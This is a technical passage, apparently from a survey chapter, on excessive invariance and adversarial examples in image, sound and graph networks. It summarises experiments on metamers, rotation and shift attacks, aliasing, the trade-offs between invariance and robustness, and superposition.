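where the last term is what z_s adds for someone who already knows z_n. Suppose that training has reduced I(y; z_n) to zero, and that it stays zero on new images in which the white pixel is missing. All the class information left in the image is then in I(y; z_s | z_n). This can't exceed I(y; z_s) unless some information appears only when z_s and z_n are combined, which the theorem assumes does not happen. The scores therefore contain everything the image still reveals about its class.

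In practice, the new loss left the error of the scores almost unchanged, at 0.38%, and raised the error of a classifier trained on z_n from 0.34% to 27.7%. Changing z_n now altered only the style of a digit. But random guessing would give an error of about 90%, so z_n still carried substantial class information and the theorem's condition did not hold.

One experiment measured the benefit by training networks on digits with an extra clue to the class and then taking the clue away. The clue was either a single white pixel, which was removed, or the texture of the background, which was assigned at random. With the clue in place, no network had an error above 0.6%.

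| Network | Loss | Error without the pixel | Error with random textures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | cross-entropy | 73.8% | 87.8% |
| Invertible network | cross-entropy | 57.1% | 73.7% |
| Invertible network | independence cross-entropy | 34.7% | 60.0% |

Jacobsen and colleagues report an improvement of up to 38 percentage points, measured against the ResNet. The new loss reduced the invertible network's own error by about 22 points in the pixel test and 14 points in the texture test. The errors were still far higher than on ordinary digits, and all the reported tests of the loss used digits.

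### Robustness inside a fixed distance

Training for robustness can force a network to ignore evidence, whereas cross-entropy only allows it to. Adversarial training, a common defence against perturbation-based examples, searches for the most harmful change to each training image within some distance ε and trains the network to give the changed image the original label. If an image of another class lies within ε of the training image, a perfectly robust network must misclassify it.

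Jacobsen and colleagues demonstrated excessive invariance on handwritten digits in 2019. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) extended the experiments and gave a general argument.

Pixel distance is a poor measure of how much an image's meaning has changed. In one example, a change of Euclidean length 19 replaces the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, while random noise of the same length is imperceptible. A network that is robust to all changes of this size must give both images the same label. If the robustness bound ε is small enough to exclude the pineapple, the defence no longer covers all noise of length 19, so some of that noise may change the network's output.

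A better distance measure would solve the problem, but finding one is as hard as the original classification task. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance measure aligned if every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. With such a measure, one could classify a new image perfectly by finding the nearest labelled image.

### Changing a digit within the limit

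To test real defences, they needed images that people would assign to a new class although the change was within the limit. The attack does not use the network at all. In the version that changes as few pixels as possible, it works as follows:

1. Take a test digit, such as an 8, and compare it with training digits of other classes. Each training digit may be rotated by up to 20 degrees, shifted by up to 6 pixels, sheared or resized to bring it closer.
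2. Choose the closest match, such as a 3, and mark the pixels where the two differ by more than half the brightness range.
3. Group the marked pixels into clusters and try every combination of clusters as a change to the 8.
4. Use a generative model of digits to select the combination that looks most like a real digit of the new class.

Successful changes affected 26 of the 784 pixels on average. A second version instead limits how much each pixel can change, to 0.3 or 0.4 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and moves every pixel as far towards its value in the matching digit as the limit allows. One member of the team also edited 50 digits by hand under these limits.

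Forty people labelled the modified digits, which were mixed with unmodified ones. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new label.

| Type of change | Share of images with a new human label |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| As few pixels as possible | 55% |
| Up to 0.3 per pixel, automatic | 21% |
| Up to 0.3 per pixel, by hand | 26% |
| Up to 0.4 per pixel, automatic | 37% |
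| Up to 0.4 per pixel, by hand | 88% |

The 55% may be slightly too high. According to Tramèr and colleagues, people kept the original label for 34 of these 100 images and reached no consensus on 18, which leaves 48. The 2019 paper gives 48 in its text and 55% in its table.

They then tested several networks on the successful images. The next table gives the percentage of images for which each network's label matched the new human label. An asterisk means that the defence was not designed for that kind or size of change.

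| Network | Few pixels | Up to 0.3 per pixel | Up to 0.4 per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 80 | 33 | 51 |
| Adversarial training, up to 0.3 per pixel | 56* | 0 | 16* |
| Adversarial training, Euclidean distance up to 2 | 27* | 5* | 19* |
| Analysis by synthesis (ABS) | 58 | 14 | 18 |
| Binary ABS | 47 | 0 | 8 |
| Sparse Fourier defence | 38 | 19* | 27* |

Every defended network did worse than the undefended one, but the size of the gap depends on which undefended network is used. The 2019 paper reported the same few-pixel results for the defended networks, but its undefended baseline scored only 54%, lower than two of them. At the limit of 0.3 per pixel, that baseline scored 0%, so there was no gap. The samples are also small, since only 21 of the 100 automatic attacks at this limit succeeded.

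Tramèr and colleagues obtained better evidence from a further experiment that varied only the strength of the defence. They trained a series of networks with limits from 0 to 0.4 per pixel. Networks trained with higher limits agreed with people less often on the altered digits. A network trained with a limit of 0.2 was already more vulnerable than an undefended one to changes of 0.3 or more. The unwanted invariance thus extended beyond the limit used in training, which robustness usually does not.

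The attack works even against a defence with a mathematical guarantee. For one network, a proof showed that on at least 87% of test digits, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could alter the network's correct answer. On the 100 automatic attacks at this limit, the network gave the original label 96% of the time, but its labels matched people's only 63% of the time. On the digits edited by hand, they matched 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it guarantees a constant answer in a region where the true class changes.

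### Why the usual tests miss it

Excessively invariant networks can do well on ordinary digits because MNIST contains few difficult images that closely resemble those digits. MNIST digits are centred, straightened and nearly black and white, so the altered images might never appear in the dataset, however large it grew.

Tramèr and colleagues use an artificial task to show how excessive invariance can arise. The first feature of each input is 1/2 or −1/2, and its sign defines the true class. The second feature is 1 or −1, and its sign agrees with the class in nearly all the collected data, though not in general. A perturbation of up to 0.99 per feature can reverse the sign of the first feature but not of the second. A classifier that reads only the second feature is therefore accurate on the collected data and extremely robust to these perturbations. But changing the first feature from 1/2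 to −0.49 changes the true class without changing the classifier's prediction.

One such feature in MNIST is the number of pixels brighter than 1/2. It is a fairly good clue that a digit in this dataset is an 8, and it remains almost as useful when each pixel changes by up to 0.4. It would be a poor clue for digits in general.

One remedy is to vary such features during training so that they no longer predict the label. When training also included slight rotations and shifts of the digits, networks became harder to train for large ε and agreed with people more often on the altered digits. But networks trained with large ε still agreed with people less often than an undefended network did.

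Tramèr and colleagues chose digits because no network for photographs was robust to large enough changes. They expect the same trade-off in photographs once stronger defences exist. Some defences for small colour photographs are already designed to resist changes of 32/255 per pixel, and earlier work showed that changes of 25/255 can fool human labellers.

### Metamers of image and sound networks

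Later work on photographs has mostly examined internal features instead of final answers, and adversarial training seems to help there. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) generated metamers at successive stages of many networks and asked people what they saw or heard.

The image experiments used 400 photographs from 16 categories. For each photograph and stage, the search started from noise and ran for 24,000 steps. A result counted as a metamer only if the network assigned it to the same category as the photograph and its features matched the photograph's far better than the features of random pairs of images match each other. Participants saw each image for 0.3 seconds and chose one of the categories.

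People recognised about 89% of the original photographs. In most networks, metamers from early stages were fully recognisable and looked much like the originals. Recognition then fell from stage to stage, to near chance (about 6%) at the last stages. Many of these late metamers looked like noise, and people's wrong answers had no detectable pattern.

The sound experiments used two-second recordings of speech, and participants had to identify the middle word from a list of 793. They recognised about 86% of the words in the original recordings, compared with 0.13% expected from guessing. Recognition again dropped sharply at late stages, where the metamers sounded like noise.

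Feather and colleagues tested several possible explanations for excessive invariance in image networks. Networks trained without labels had similar metamers, as did networks trained on much larger datasets. Training on images with altered textures, which makes networks rely more on shape, did not help either.

Adversarial training made metamers more recognisable in every image network tested, while training with random perturbations of the same size did not. For sound, adversarial training helped in four of five cases when the perturbations changed the waveform, and it helped more when they changed a later representation modelled on the ear. Metamers from late stages were still harder to recognise than natural images or sounds.

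Robustness alone does not explain the improvement. Across 25 adversarially trained image networks, the correlation between robustness and metamer recognition was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Two modified versions of AlexNet were about equally robust, but one had much more recognisable metamers. That version had added filters that remove fine detail before each subsampling step, so that the detail does not turn into false coarse patterns.

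Metamers from the late layers of standard networks were usually unrecognisable to other networks too. This suggests that many invariances are specific to one network and not required by the task. Adversarial training seems to remove some of these invariances, since it also made metamers easier for other networks to recognise.

These results are compatible with the trade-off for digits. A metamer search can move any distance from the original and has to match all the features at a given stage of the network. The attack on digits stays within ε and only has to keep the final class the same. An adversarially trained network could represent a 3 and a nearby 5 with clearly different features and still assign them to the same class.

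### Graph networks

A graph network computes features for each node of a graph, such as a paper in a citation network, by combining the node's own data with that of its neighbours. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) kept the graph's connections fixed and searched for different node data that would produce almost the same features in the first layer.

The search succeeded for six types of network on five datasets. In one standard network on the citation dataset Cora, the new node data had a cosine similarity of 0.11 to the original, where 1 means the same direction, but the network still predicted the same class for 96% of nodes. Metamers from deeper layers differed more. Wider layers, adversarial training and replacing ReLU with an activation that does not set negative numbers to zero all reduced the problem.

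The paper did not test whether people could interpret the metamers, and low cosine similarity does not prove that the useful content is gone. When the researchers trained networks on PubMed metamers from other networks and tested them on the original data, accuracy fell by less than five percentage points. The unchanged connections between nodes may partly explain the small drop.

They also tried to find metamers by changing the connections instead. The resulting graphs scored close to 100% on a measure of structural similarity, but only about 80% of the predictions matched. They conclude that such metamers do not seem to exist for the two networks they tested. A failed search is weak evidence for this, and a simple counterexample exists when all nodes carry the same data. Every node has two neighbours in both a ring of six nodes and a pair of separate triangles, so the usual graph networks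 compute the same features for every node in both graphs.

### Searching without gradients

The search by Tausani and colleagues maximises differences at one stage while keeping a later unit steady. It needs no gradients, so in principle it could also work on neurons in a living brain. An image generator turns a list of 4,096 numbers into a picture. An evolutionary algorithm runs for up to 500 rounds, each time comparing 50 pictures and using the best 30% to produce the next set.

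They applied it mainly to the output units of ResNet50, one for each class. The kind of invariance depended on the stage at which they maximised the difference. Maximising it at the pixel level mostly changed brightness and contrast. Doing so at a middle stage changed texture and colour, and at a late stage it produced new viewpoints or several copies of the object.

In an adversarially trained ResNet50, the unit's response fell by 34% on average when the search maximised pixel differences. Even so, most of the invariant images activated their unit as strongly as the top 0.1% of natural images.

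In a test with 25 people and 12 categories, images from the adversarially trained network were more recognisable than those from the standard one, though the gap narrowed with depth. People recognised the standard network's images best when the search had maximised differences at a late stage, and the adversarially trained network's images best when it had maximised pixel differences.

Depth means something different in this experiment than in that of Feather and colleagues, which may explain why the trend for the standard network seems to contradict their finding that late metamers were the least recognisable. A late metamer matches the original image at a late stage of the network and can differ from it in any way at earlier stages. Tausani and colleagues make the images differ at the chosen stage and require only one later unit to respond similarly to them.

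The generator also makes their images easier to recognise, because it learned from natural pictures and can hardly produce noise. When Feather and colleagues added a preference for smooth images to their own search, recognition also improved, but less than with adversarial training. They normally avoid such preferences because these can hide how far a network's invariances differ from human ones.

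### Do unnatural inputs matter?

A poor result in the metamer test does not predict how often a network will fail in normal use. People are unlikely to encounter noise that happens to match the features of a dog photograph, and networks with unrecognisable metamers can still agree well with people on ordinary images and sounds. Across 26 image networks, Feather and colleagues found no significant correlation between the recognisability of final-stage metamers and accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of images, such as line drawings.

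Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025) also support this objection in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*. They compared pairs of networks trained to the same level of robustness. As robustness increased, the networks agreed more often on metamers but less often on ordinary photographs, so the trend on metamers can even be the opposite of the trend on ordinary images.

But metamers can look natural. Klabunde and colleagues started their searches from a photograph of a different class than the target, instead of from noise. For standard networks, the resulting image looked almost the same as the starting photograph, although its features in the second-to-last layer nearly matched those of the target. The images that Jacobsen and colleagues produced with their invertible network also looked close to natural.

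Excessive invariance can also cause errors without any search for adversarial inputs. In the white-pixel test, removing one pixel raised the error from zero to between 57% and 74%, although the digits remained legible. An adversary can choose such rare inputs. The hand-edited digits were within the limit that the certified defence was supposed to cover.

Feather and colleagues concede that differences on unusual inputs are unsurprising, because many different networks can fit the same training data equally well. But they point out that the differences are not inevitable, since modest changes to training and architecture reduced them. They also expect the differences to cause problems when engineers use a network to improve a signal, for example to make speech clearer, because the optimised signal may suit the network but not a listener.

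People might have peculiar invariances of their own, so the mismatch may not be a defect specific to networks. Feather and colleagues could not test this directly because their search requires access to a system's internal responses. *MAME*, a method for exploring metamers, uses feedback from human observers instead.

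## Approximate invariance and adversarial examples

A classifier can fail to distinguish two digits and still change its answer when an image shifts by one pixel. A small shift or rotation that changes the answer produces a perturbation-based adversarial example, because the true label stays the same. Exact invariance to shifts and rotations rules these examples out. It is less clear whether it also protects against small changes to individual pixels, because some studies find that symmetry makes networks more robust and others find the opposite.

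### Measuring the invariance error

Let F be the map from an input to its features and g a member of the symmetry group. The invariance error at x is

‖F(gx) − F(x)‖.

An invariance error occurs when two members of the same orbit get different features, so it is always zero for an exact invariant. It is the reverse of a near-collision, in which members of different orbits get nearly the same features. One can average the error over the group, but an attacker looks for its largest value.

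*Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne, 2026) corrects for the scale of the features by dividing the distance that an attack moves a feature vector by the median distance between the feature vectors of unaltered images. The paper studies pixel attacks on small networks for MNIST digits, but the same measure works for rotations.

Even a large error changes the predicted label only if it moves the features across a decision boundary. In *Can we have it all?*, Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021) therefore measure the rate of invariance, the share of test images whose predicted label stays the same after a random transformation.

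Feature movement and accuracy can rank networks differently. Ismalej and colleagues compared three kinds of adversarial training. At the larger perturbation sizes, the networks that lost the least accuracy under the attack they were trained on also had the features that moved furthest, averaged over all three attacks. Much of this disagreement arose because the attacks differed in strength. The attack these networks were trained on lowered an undefended network's accuracy by 5.5 percentage points, while another attack of the same nominal size lowered it by 23.2. When all the networks faced the stronger attack at the largest size, the same network did best on both measures.

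### Attacks by rotation and translation

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, looked for the most harmful combination of a rotation by up to 30 degrees and a shift by up to about 10% of the image size. The attack has only three parameters, an angle and two shifts, so an attacker can try a grid of values. Their grid had 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts, or 775 combinations. They compared it with a single random transformation, the worst of ten random ones, and 200 steps of gradient ascent on the three parameters. The table gives the percentage accuracy of ordinary networks of the time. CIFAR-10 consists of small colour photographs in ten classes.

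| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3 | 92.6 | 76.0 |
| One random transformation | 94.2 | 60.9 | 63.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 79.8 | 62.7 | 63.1 |
| Worst of ten random transformations | 73.3 | 20.1 | 47.8 |
| Grid | 26.0 | 2.8 | 31.4 |

Accuracy on random transformations can be much higher than worst-case accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the network classified 61% of randomly transformed images correctly, but for fewer than 3% of images was it correct under every transformation in the grid. Gradient ascent was no better at fooling the network than a single random transformation, because the loss has many low peaks as the angle and shifts vary, and gradient ascent gets stuck on them. Gradients usually work well for pixel attacks, so someone who uses the same tools for rotations may wrongly conclude that a network is safe. The random and grid attacks don't need access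 to the network's weights.

Training on randomly rotated and shifted images raised accuracy under the grid attack to 96% on MNIST and 59% on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, accuracy under attack reached only 33%, and accuracy on unaltered photographs fell from 76% to 66%. Training on the worst of ten random transformations of each image raised ImageNet accuracy under attack to 53%. Adding a vote over the network's predictions for several randomly transformed copies of each test image raised it to 56%.

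An attacker can also combine a transformation g with a small pixel change δ, searching for the pair that most harms the network's prediction on gx + δ. Engstrom and colleagues found that the accuracy losses from the two kinds of attack roughly add up. Training against pixel changes gave little or no protection against the grid attack, raising accuracy under that attack from 2.8% to 6.0% on CIFAR-10 but lowering it from 26% to 1.2% on MNIST. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) tested training schemes that alternate between the two kinds of attack. In all but one setting, the best of these schemes was less robust than a network that specialised in that setting.

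For an exact invariant, the transformation adds nothing to the combined attack, because

F(gx + δ) = F(x + g⁻¹δ).

A shift or quarter turn only rearranges the pixels of δ, so g⁻¹δ is the same size as δ. An attacker who can both transform the image and change its pixels therefore achieves no more against an invariant classifier than one who can only change pixels. But Kamath and colleagues point out that a pixel change that fools an invariant classifier on one image also fools it on every transformed copy, if the attacker transforms the change in the same way.

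### Downsampling and aliasing

Convolution is equivariant to shifts, so summing or averaging its output over all positions gives a shift-invariant result. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, explain that this reasoning ignores subsampling. Suppose a network subsamples the signal (3,1,0,0) by keeping only entries 0 and 2, then adds them to get 3. Shifting the signal by one place gives (0,3,1,0) and changes the sum to 1, while shifting it by two restores the sum to 3. The network is exactly invariant to even shifts, but odd shifts of this signal give an invariance error of 2.

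In terms of the Fourier coefficients, the sum of the two entries is (X(0) + X(2))/2. A shift by one place reverses the sign of X(2), so the sum changes from (4 + 2)/2 = 3 to (4 − 2)/2 = 1. X(2) is the coefficient of the alternating wave, which is too fine for two samples to represent and so appears as a false constant, an effect called aliasing. Averaging each entry with its left neighbour before subsampling removes this wave. The signal becomes (1.5, 2, 0.5, 0), and entries 0 and 2 still add up to 2 after a shift by any whole number of places.

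Deep networks subsample repeatedly. In InceptionResNetV2, the combined subsampling factor is 60, so Azulay and Weiss expect exact invariance for only one in 3,600 (60²) translations. Across the five networks in their table, the predicted class changed in 5% to 14% of cases when they shifted the crop of an ImageNet photograph by one pixel, and in 11% to 29% when they shifted a small copy of the photograph by one pixel on a black background. They did not search for a harmful shift, so these are failure rates without an adversary.

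Blurring before each subsampling step solves only part of the problem, because nonlinear layers create new fine detail. Suppose a signal on eight pixels is a wave with three cycles, and a layer squares it. The square contains a wave with six cycles, which has the same values at those pixels as a wave with two cycles. If the original wave moves right by a tenth of a pixel, this false two-cycle wave moves left by three tenths. The error disappears when the shift is a whole pixel, because the false wave repeats every four pixels and moving it three pixels left is the same as moving it one pixel right.

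Tests that use only whole-pixel shifts therefore miss this kind of error. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, measure the response to an infinitesimal transformation instead. If T(t) rotates or shifts the image by an amount t and T′(t) transforms the features in the matching way, the Lie derivative of F at x is the rate of change of

T′(t)⁻¹ F(T(t) x) at t = 0.

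For features that should be invariant, T′(t) is the identity, and the Lie derivative is how fast the features change as the image begins to move. Gruver and colleagues average its squared length over many images and divide by the number of outputs. The chain rule splits the Lie derivative into one contribution per layer, each equal to the layer's own error multiplied by how much later layers magnify it.

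In convolutional networks, much of the error came from downsampling and nonlinear layers. In vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, the step that creates the patches contributed the most. For one convolutional network, the breakdown by layer was almost the same for rotations and changes of scale as for shifts, which suggests that aliasing is the common cause. Across hundreds of networks, the larger and more accurate ones tended to have smaller errors, and many transformers ended up more equivariant than convolutional networks. The measure averages over tiny transformations, so a low value does not rule out a harmful 20-degree rotation of a particular image.

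### Interpolation and image borders

A shift by half a pixel requires interpolation. Linear interpolation turns (3,1,0,0) into (1.5, 2, 0.5, 0), so the maximum falls from 3 to 2, although the maximum is exactly invariant to whole-pixel shifts. A second half-pixel shift gives (0.75, 1.75, 1.25, 0.25) instead of the (0,3,1,0) that one whole-pixel shift would give, and no later shift can restore the lost detail. Interpolated shifts and rotations of a pixel grid therefore do not form a group, and a network can be exactly invariant to quarter turns but still respond to a turn of 10 degrees.

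Rotating a square photograph also pushes its corners out of view and leaves empty pixels to fill. To test whether this explained their results, Engstrom and colleagues first placed every image on a larger black canvas so that rotation cut nothing off. The grid attack still reduced accuracy to 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15% on ImageNet, so the missing corners were not the cause. The filling does matter, however, because accuracy dropped significantly when they trained a network with black filling and tested it with mirrored filling, or the other way round. Many convolutional networks also surround their feature maps with zeros, so a filter near the edge can respond to the border as well as to the image.

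### Learned and built-in invariance

Designers can build invariance into a network by making it share weights across transformed positions, or train an ordinary network on transformed copies of the data. Azulay and Weiss expect the two methods to behave differently on unfamiliar images. For example, a classifier that uses only the power spectrum treats any pattern and its shifted copies alike, even if it has never seen the pattern. A network that has learned from shifted photographs may do so only for images that resemble them. Training photographs tend to show objects in typical positions and sizes, and Azulay and Weiss found that invariance weakened on images where the positions or sizes were unusual.

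*Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks* (2025) proves that, for linear networks with a squared-error loss, built-in invariance and training on transformed copies lead to the same best solutions. A penalty on the invariance error has the same optimum but adds critical points, where the gradient is zero. A linear map that is invariant on inputs spanning the whole space is invariant everywhere, but a nonlinear network can be invariant only near its training data.

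Moskalev and colleagues (2023), in *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying*, examined which pixels influence the output of networks that had learned invariance from data, and concluded that these networks do not acquire the genuine invariance that shared weights provide. Adding a penalty on the invariance error brought the networks much closer to genuine invariance, partly by making them less sensitive to any change in the input. This reduced sensitivity could also merge inputs that the network needs to tell apart.

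### One bright pixel and one dark pixel

Even exact invariance can leave a classifier fragile. *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (Singla, Ge et al., 2021) demonstrates this with two classes of one image each. One image has a single bright pixel on a grey background, and in the other the same pixel is dark. Suppose each image has 28 by 28 pixels (784 in total), and grey is 0, bright is 1 and dark is −1. The distance between the images is then 2.

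A linear classifier gives each pixel a weight and classifies the image by the sign of the weighted sum. The best one uses only the pixel that differs. Each image is then at distance 1 from the decision boundary, so an adversary has to turn that pixel completely grey to reach it.

Now suppose the classifier must also give every cyclically shifted copy of an image the same answer. Averaged over all shifts, a weighted sum of the pixels equals the mean weight times their plain sum. Unequal weights increase the margin at some positions only by reducing it at others, so the best classifier weights all pixels equally. Its output then depends only on their sum, which is 1 for the bright image and −1 for the dark one. An adversary can bring the bright image's sum to zero by darkening every pixel by 1/784. This change has length √784/784 = 1/28, or about 0.036. With 256 grey levels between −1 and 1,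 it amounts to about a sixth of a level per pixel. For an image with d pixels the length is 1/√d, so the classifier is more fragile on larger images.

Shift invariance alone does not make the distance this small. Consider a classifier that compares a new image with every shifted copy of both originals and chooses the class of the nearest. It is also shift-invariant, but not linear. The orbits of the bright and dark images are √2 apart, since the nearest copies have their special pixels in different places. Changing an image by some amount changes its distance to each orbit by at most that amount, so an adversary needs a change of at least √2/2, or about 0.71. Lowering the bright pixel to 0.5 and another pixel to −0.5 achieves this minimum, but a person would find the resulting image ambiguous too.

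| Classifier | Shift-invariant | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Best linear | no | 1 |
| Best shift-invariant linear | yes | 0.036 |
| Nearest orbit | yes | 0.71 |

The symmetry therefore accounts for the drop from 1 to 0.71, and the restriction to linear classifiers accounts for the rest of the drop. The nearest-orbit classifier is easy to compute with two max filters, because it only checks whether the brightest pixel is further from grey than the darkest one.

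But training may not find it. Singla and colleagues proved, under certain assumptions, that a two-layer convolutional network with infinitely many channels and average pooling learns the linear boundary where the pixels sum to zero. In their experiments, a change of about 1/√d fooled a real shift-invariant network, while a fully connected network, which has no built-in symmetry, required a change close to 1.

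### Invariance and robustness in trained networks

Singla and colleagues then varied the amount of shift invariance in networks trained on MNIST. The networks had 1,000 filters as large as the image, and the filters slid over it by different amounts. The network without sliding, which is fully connected, gave a digit and a randomly shifted copy the same label in 18% of cases. The network with full sliding did so in 98%. The more invariant networks were less robust to pixel attacks.

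The same pattern appeared in larger networks. On CIFAR-10, AlexNet's prediction stayed the same after 35% of shifts, compared with more than 75% for several ResNets, and AlexNet's accuracy fell more slowly as the attack grew stronger. On ImageNet, vision transformers were less shift-invariant and more robust than the convolutional networks in the comparison. These networks differ in many other ways, so the MNIST experiment is better evidence that invariance itself contributes to lower robustness.

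Shift invariance can also increase robustness, depending on the data. In one artificial dataset, each class contained 50 random vectors of length 2,000, all at right angles to one another. An attack needed an average change of 0.113 to fool a fully connected network and 0.033 to fool a shift-invariant one. In another dataset, one class contained waves with odd frequencies and the other waves with even frequencies. The average change needed was 0.129 for the fully connected network and 0.272 for the shift-invariant one. Shifting a wave gives a combination of the sine and cosine of the same frequency, so the shifted copies add no dimensions, whereas the shifted copies of a single random vector span all 2,000. Singla and colleagues tentatively conclude that shift invariance reduces robustness when the shifted copies bring the classes closer to a linear boundary.

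Kamath and colleagues found a trade-off between invariance to rotations and robustness to pixel changes. Training networks on larger random rotations raised the rate of invariance but reduced robustness to pixel changes, and training against larger pixel changes had the opposite effect. This held for both ordinary and group-equivariant networks. Training for one goal and then the other did not help, because the network lost the first kind of robustness while learning the second. Gradually increasing the difficulty of both gave a better balance.

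They also proved a trade-off for an artificial task in which each input has one strong feature, which indicates the correct class with probability p, and many weak ones. Each weak feature is slightly informative, but together they predict the class very accurately. A rotation changes the order of the weak features, while an adversary can shift each of them just enough to make them all indicate the wrong class.

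Suppose p is 90% and a classifier is right on 99% of rotated inputs. The strong feature points to the wrong class on 10% of these inputs, and the classifier can be wrong on at most a tenth of that group, so it must nearly always rely on the weak features when the two disagree. After an attack, the strong feature is correct on most inputs and the weak ones point to the wrong class. The classifier still relies on the weak features, so its accuracy is at most 9%. The same argument applies to accuracy on unrotated inputs, so by this reasoning, the low accuracy is due more to the weak features than to the rotations.

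Wang, Uddin and colleagues (2025) report in *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* that equivariant layers can make networks more robust. They replaced the first layer of a convolutional network with three parallel branches, one ordinary, one equivariant to quarter turns and one equivariant to changes of scale. They attacked it with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step along the gradient, and projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many steps while keeping the total change within a set limit. Without adversarial training, the three-branch network was generally the most robust on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. A ten-layer network with only equivariant layers was 73% accurate under FGSM and 65% accurate under PGD when each CIFAR-10 pixel could change by up to 0.01.

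The benefit depended heavily on how Wang and colleagues combined the layers. Ten-layer networks that applied equivariant and ordinary layers in sequence, or learned a weight for each branch, fell below 15% accuracy under FGSM at larger perturbations and to almost zero under PGD. They also attacked noisy, blurred and otherwise degraded photographs. With changes of 0.01 per pixel, the ordinary network classified 7.3% of these correctly, the network with one ordinary and one rotation branch 13.6%, and the three-branch network only about 3%.

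Their theoretical argument is that an equivariant classifier should be smoother because its gradient has the same length everywhere on an orbit. But a gradient of constant length can still be large. The shift-invariant linear classifier in the one-pixel example has the same gradient at every image, and it is by far the most fragile of the three.

Exact invariance generally does little to limit how a network responds to pixel changes. Quarter turns change a typical image substantially, so invariance to them makes the network give the same output for four distant images without limiting its gradient at any of them. Arbitrary rotations and translations have three parameters, so invariance to all of them keeps the output constant along at most three of the 784 directions around an image, and an adversary can use the rest.

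Kamath and colleagues varied how often the final answer stays the same under rotation, whereas Wang and colleagues changed the layers. Their networks with an ordinary branch may still give a different answer when an image is rotated. Part of their improvement could come from the greater variety of features.

### Fragile features and superposition

Two other explanations of adversarial examples do not depend on symmetry. In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues proposed that images contain features that help predict the class but that a tiny change can reverse. A network trained for accuracy uses these fragile features, and an adversary changes them. The weak features in Kamath and colleagues' task are of this kind.

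The other explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The features cannot all be at right angles, so activating one also partly activates or suppresses others. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) found that vulnerability to adversarial examples more than tripled as superposition formed in small networks.

A network with four classes and two feature dimensions shows how the attack works. Each input has four numbers, where xᵢ is the evidence for class i, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. The network stores only x₁ − x₃ and x₂ − x₄. These two numbers are the scores of classes 1 and 2, and their negatives are the scores of classes 3 and 4.

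For the input (1, 0.6, 0, 0.2), class 1 has a score of 1 and class 2 a score of 0.4. An adversary can change every entry by 0.16 to get (0.84, 0.76, 0.16, 0.04). Class 1 still has the most evidence, but the scores are now 0.68 and 0.72, so the network predicts class 2. Half of the change in the scores comes from the evidence for classes 3 and 4, which should not matter in a choice between classes 1 and 2.

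The same network also has adversarial collisions. The inputs (0.6, 0.3, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0.5) both produce the numbers 0.6 and 0.3, although the first belongs to class 1 and the second to class 2.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, derived the best attack for linear networks of this type. It changes each input in proportion to the inner product of the direction for that input's class with the difference between the directions of the target class and the original class. In networks with 6 to 90 classes and a third as many dimensions, attacks found by PGD closely matched this prediction (cosine similarity 0.92 to 0.97). When they gave a network as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples, because every change that altered the network's answer also altered the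 correct answer.

### Experiments that separate the explanations

The three explanations make different predictions about what would help:

| Cause | What should increase robustness | Example without the other causes |
|---|---|---|
| Shift invariance with a linear boundary | Less invariance, or a classifier that compares orbits | One bright and one dark pixel |
| Fragile features | Ignoring weak patterns, at some cost in accuracy | One strong and many weak features (Kamath and colleagues) |
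| Superposition | More dimensions or fewer features | More classes than dimensions (Stevinson and colleagues) |

In Stevinson and colleagues' task, every input entry is real evidence for exactly one class and the network has no built-in symmetry, so neither fragile features nor invariance can explain the network's adversarial examples. These examples disappear when the network has enough dimensions. More dimensions would not help in Kamath and colleagues' task, because the trade-off applies to every possible classifier.

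It is less clear that superposition explains the one-pixel example. If a shortage of dimensions were the cause, a wider network should be more robust, but the theorem of Singla and colleagues applies to infinitely wide networks. Still, one could call the sum of the pixels an extreme case of superposition, since 784 values share one dimension.

A well-known experiment by Ilyas and colleagues is consistent with both explanations of adversarial examples, fragile features and superposition. They altered images slightly so that a network mistook them for another class, relabeled them as that class, and trained a new network on them. The new network did well on ordinary images, which suggests that the alterations contained useful patterns. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that superposition predicts the same result, because the alterations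 activate combinations of features that are useful in their own right.

Attacks on one network often fool another. If fragile features are the cause, networks should share weaknesses because they learn the same patterns. If superposition is the cause, networks should share weaknesses only when they arrange their features similarly. Stevinson and colleagues tested this by changing which inputs tended to be active together, which let them control the arrangement. When the inputs were independent, networks arranged their features differently and 5% of attacks transferred. When pairs of inputs were active together, 33% transferred. A pattern that linked all the classes led to nearly identical arrangements, and 98% of attacks transferred. This test would be harder to interpret for photographs, because similar training data could produce both the same fragile features and the same arrangement.

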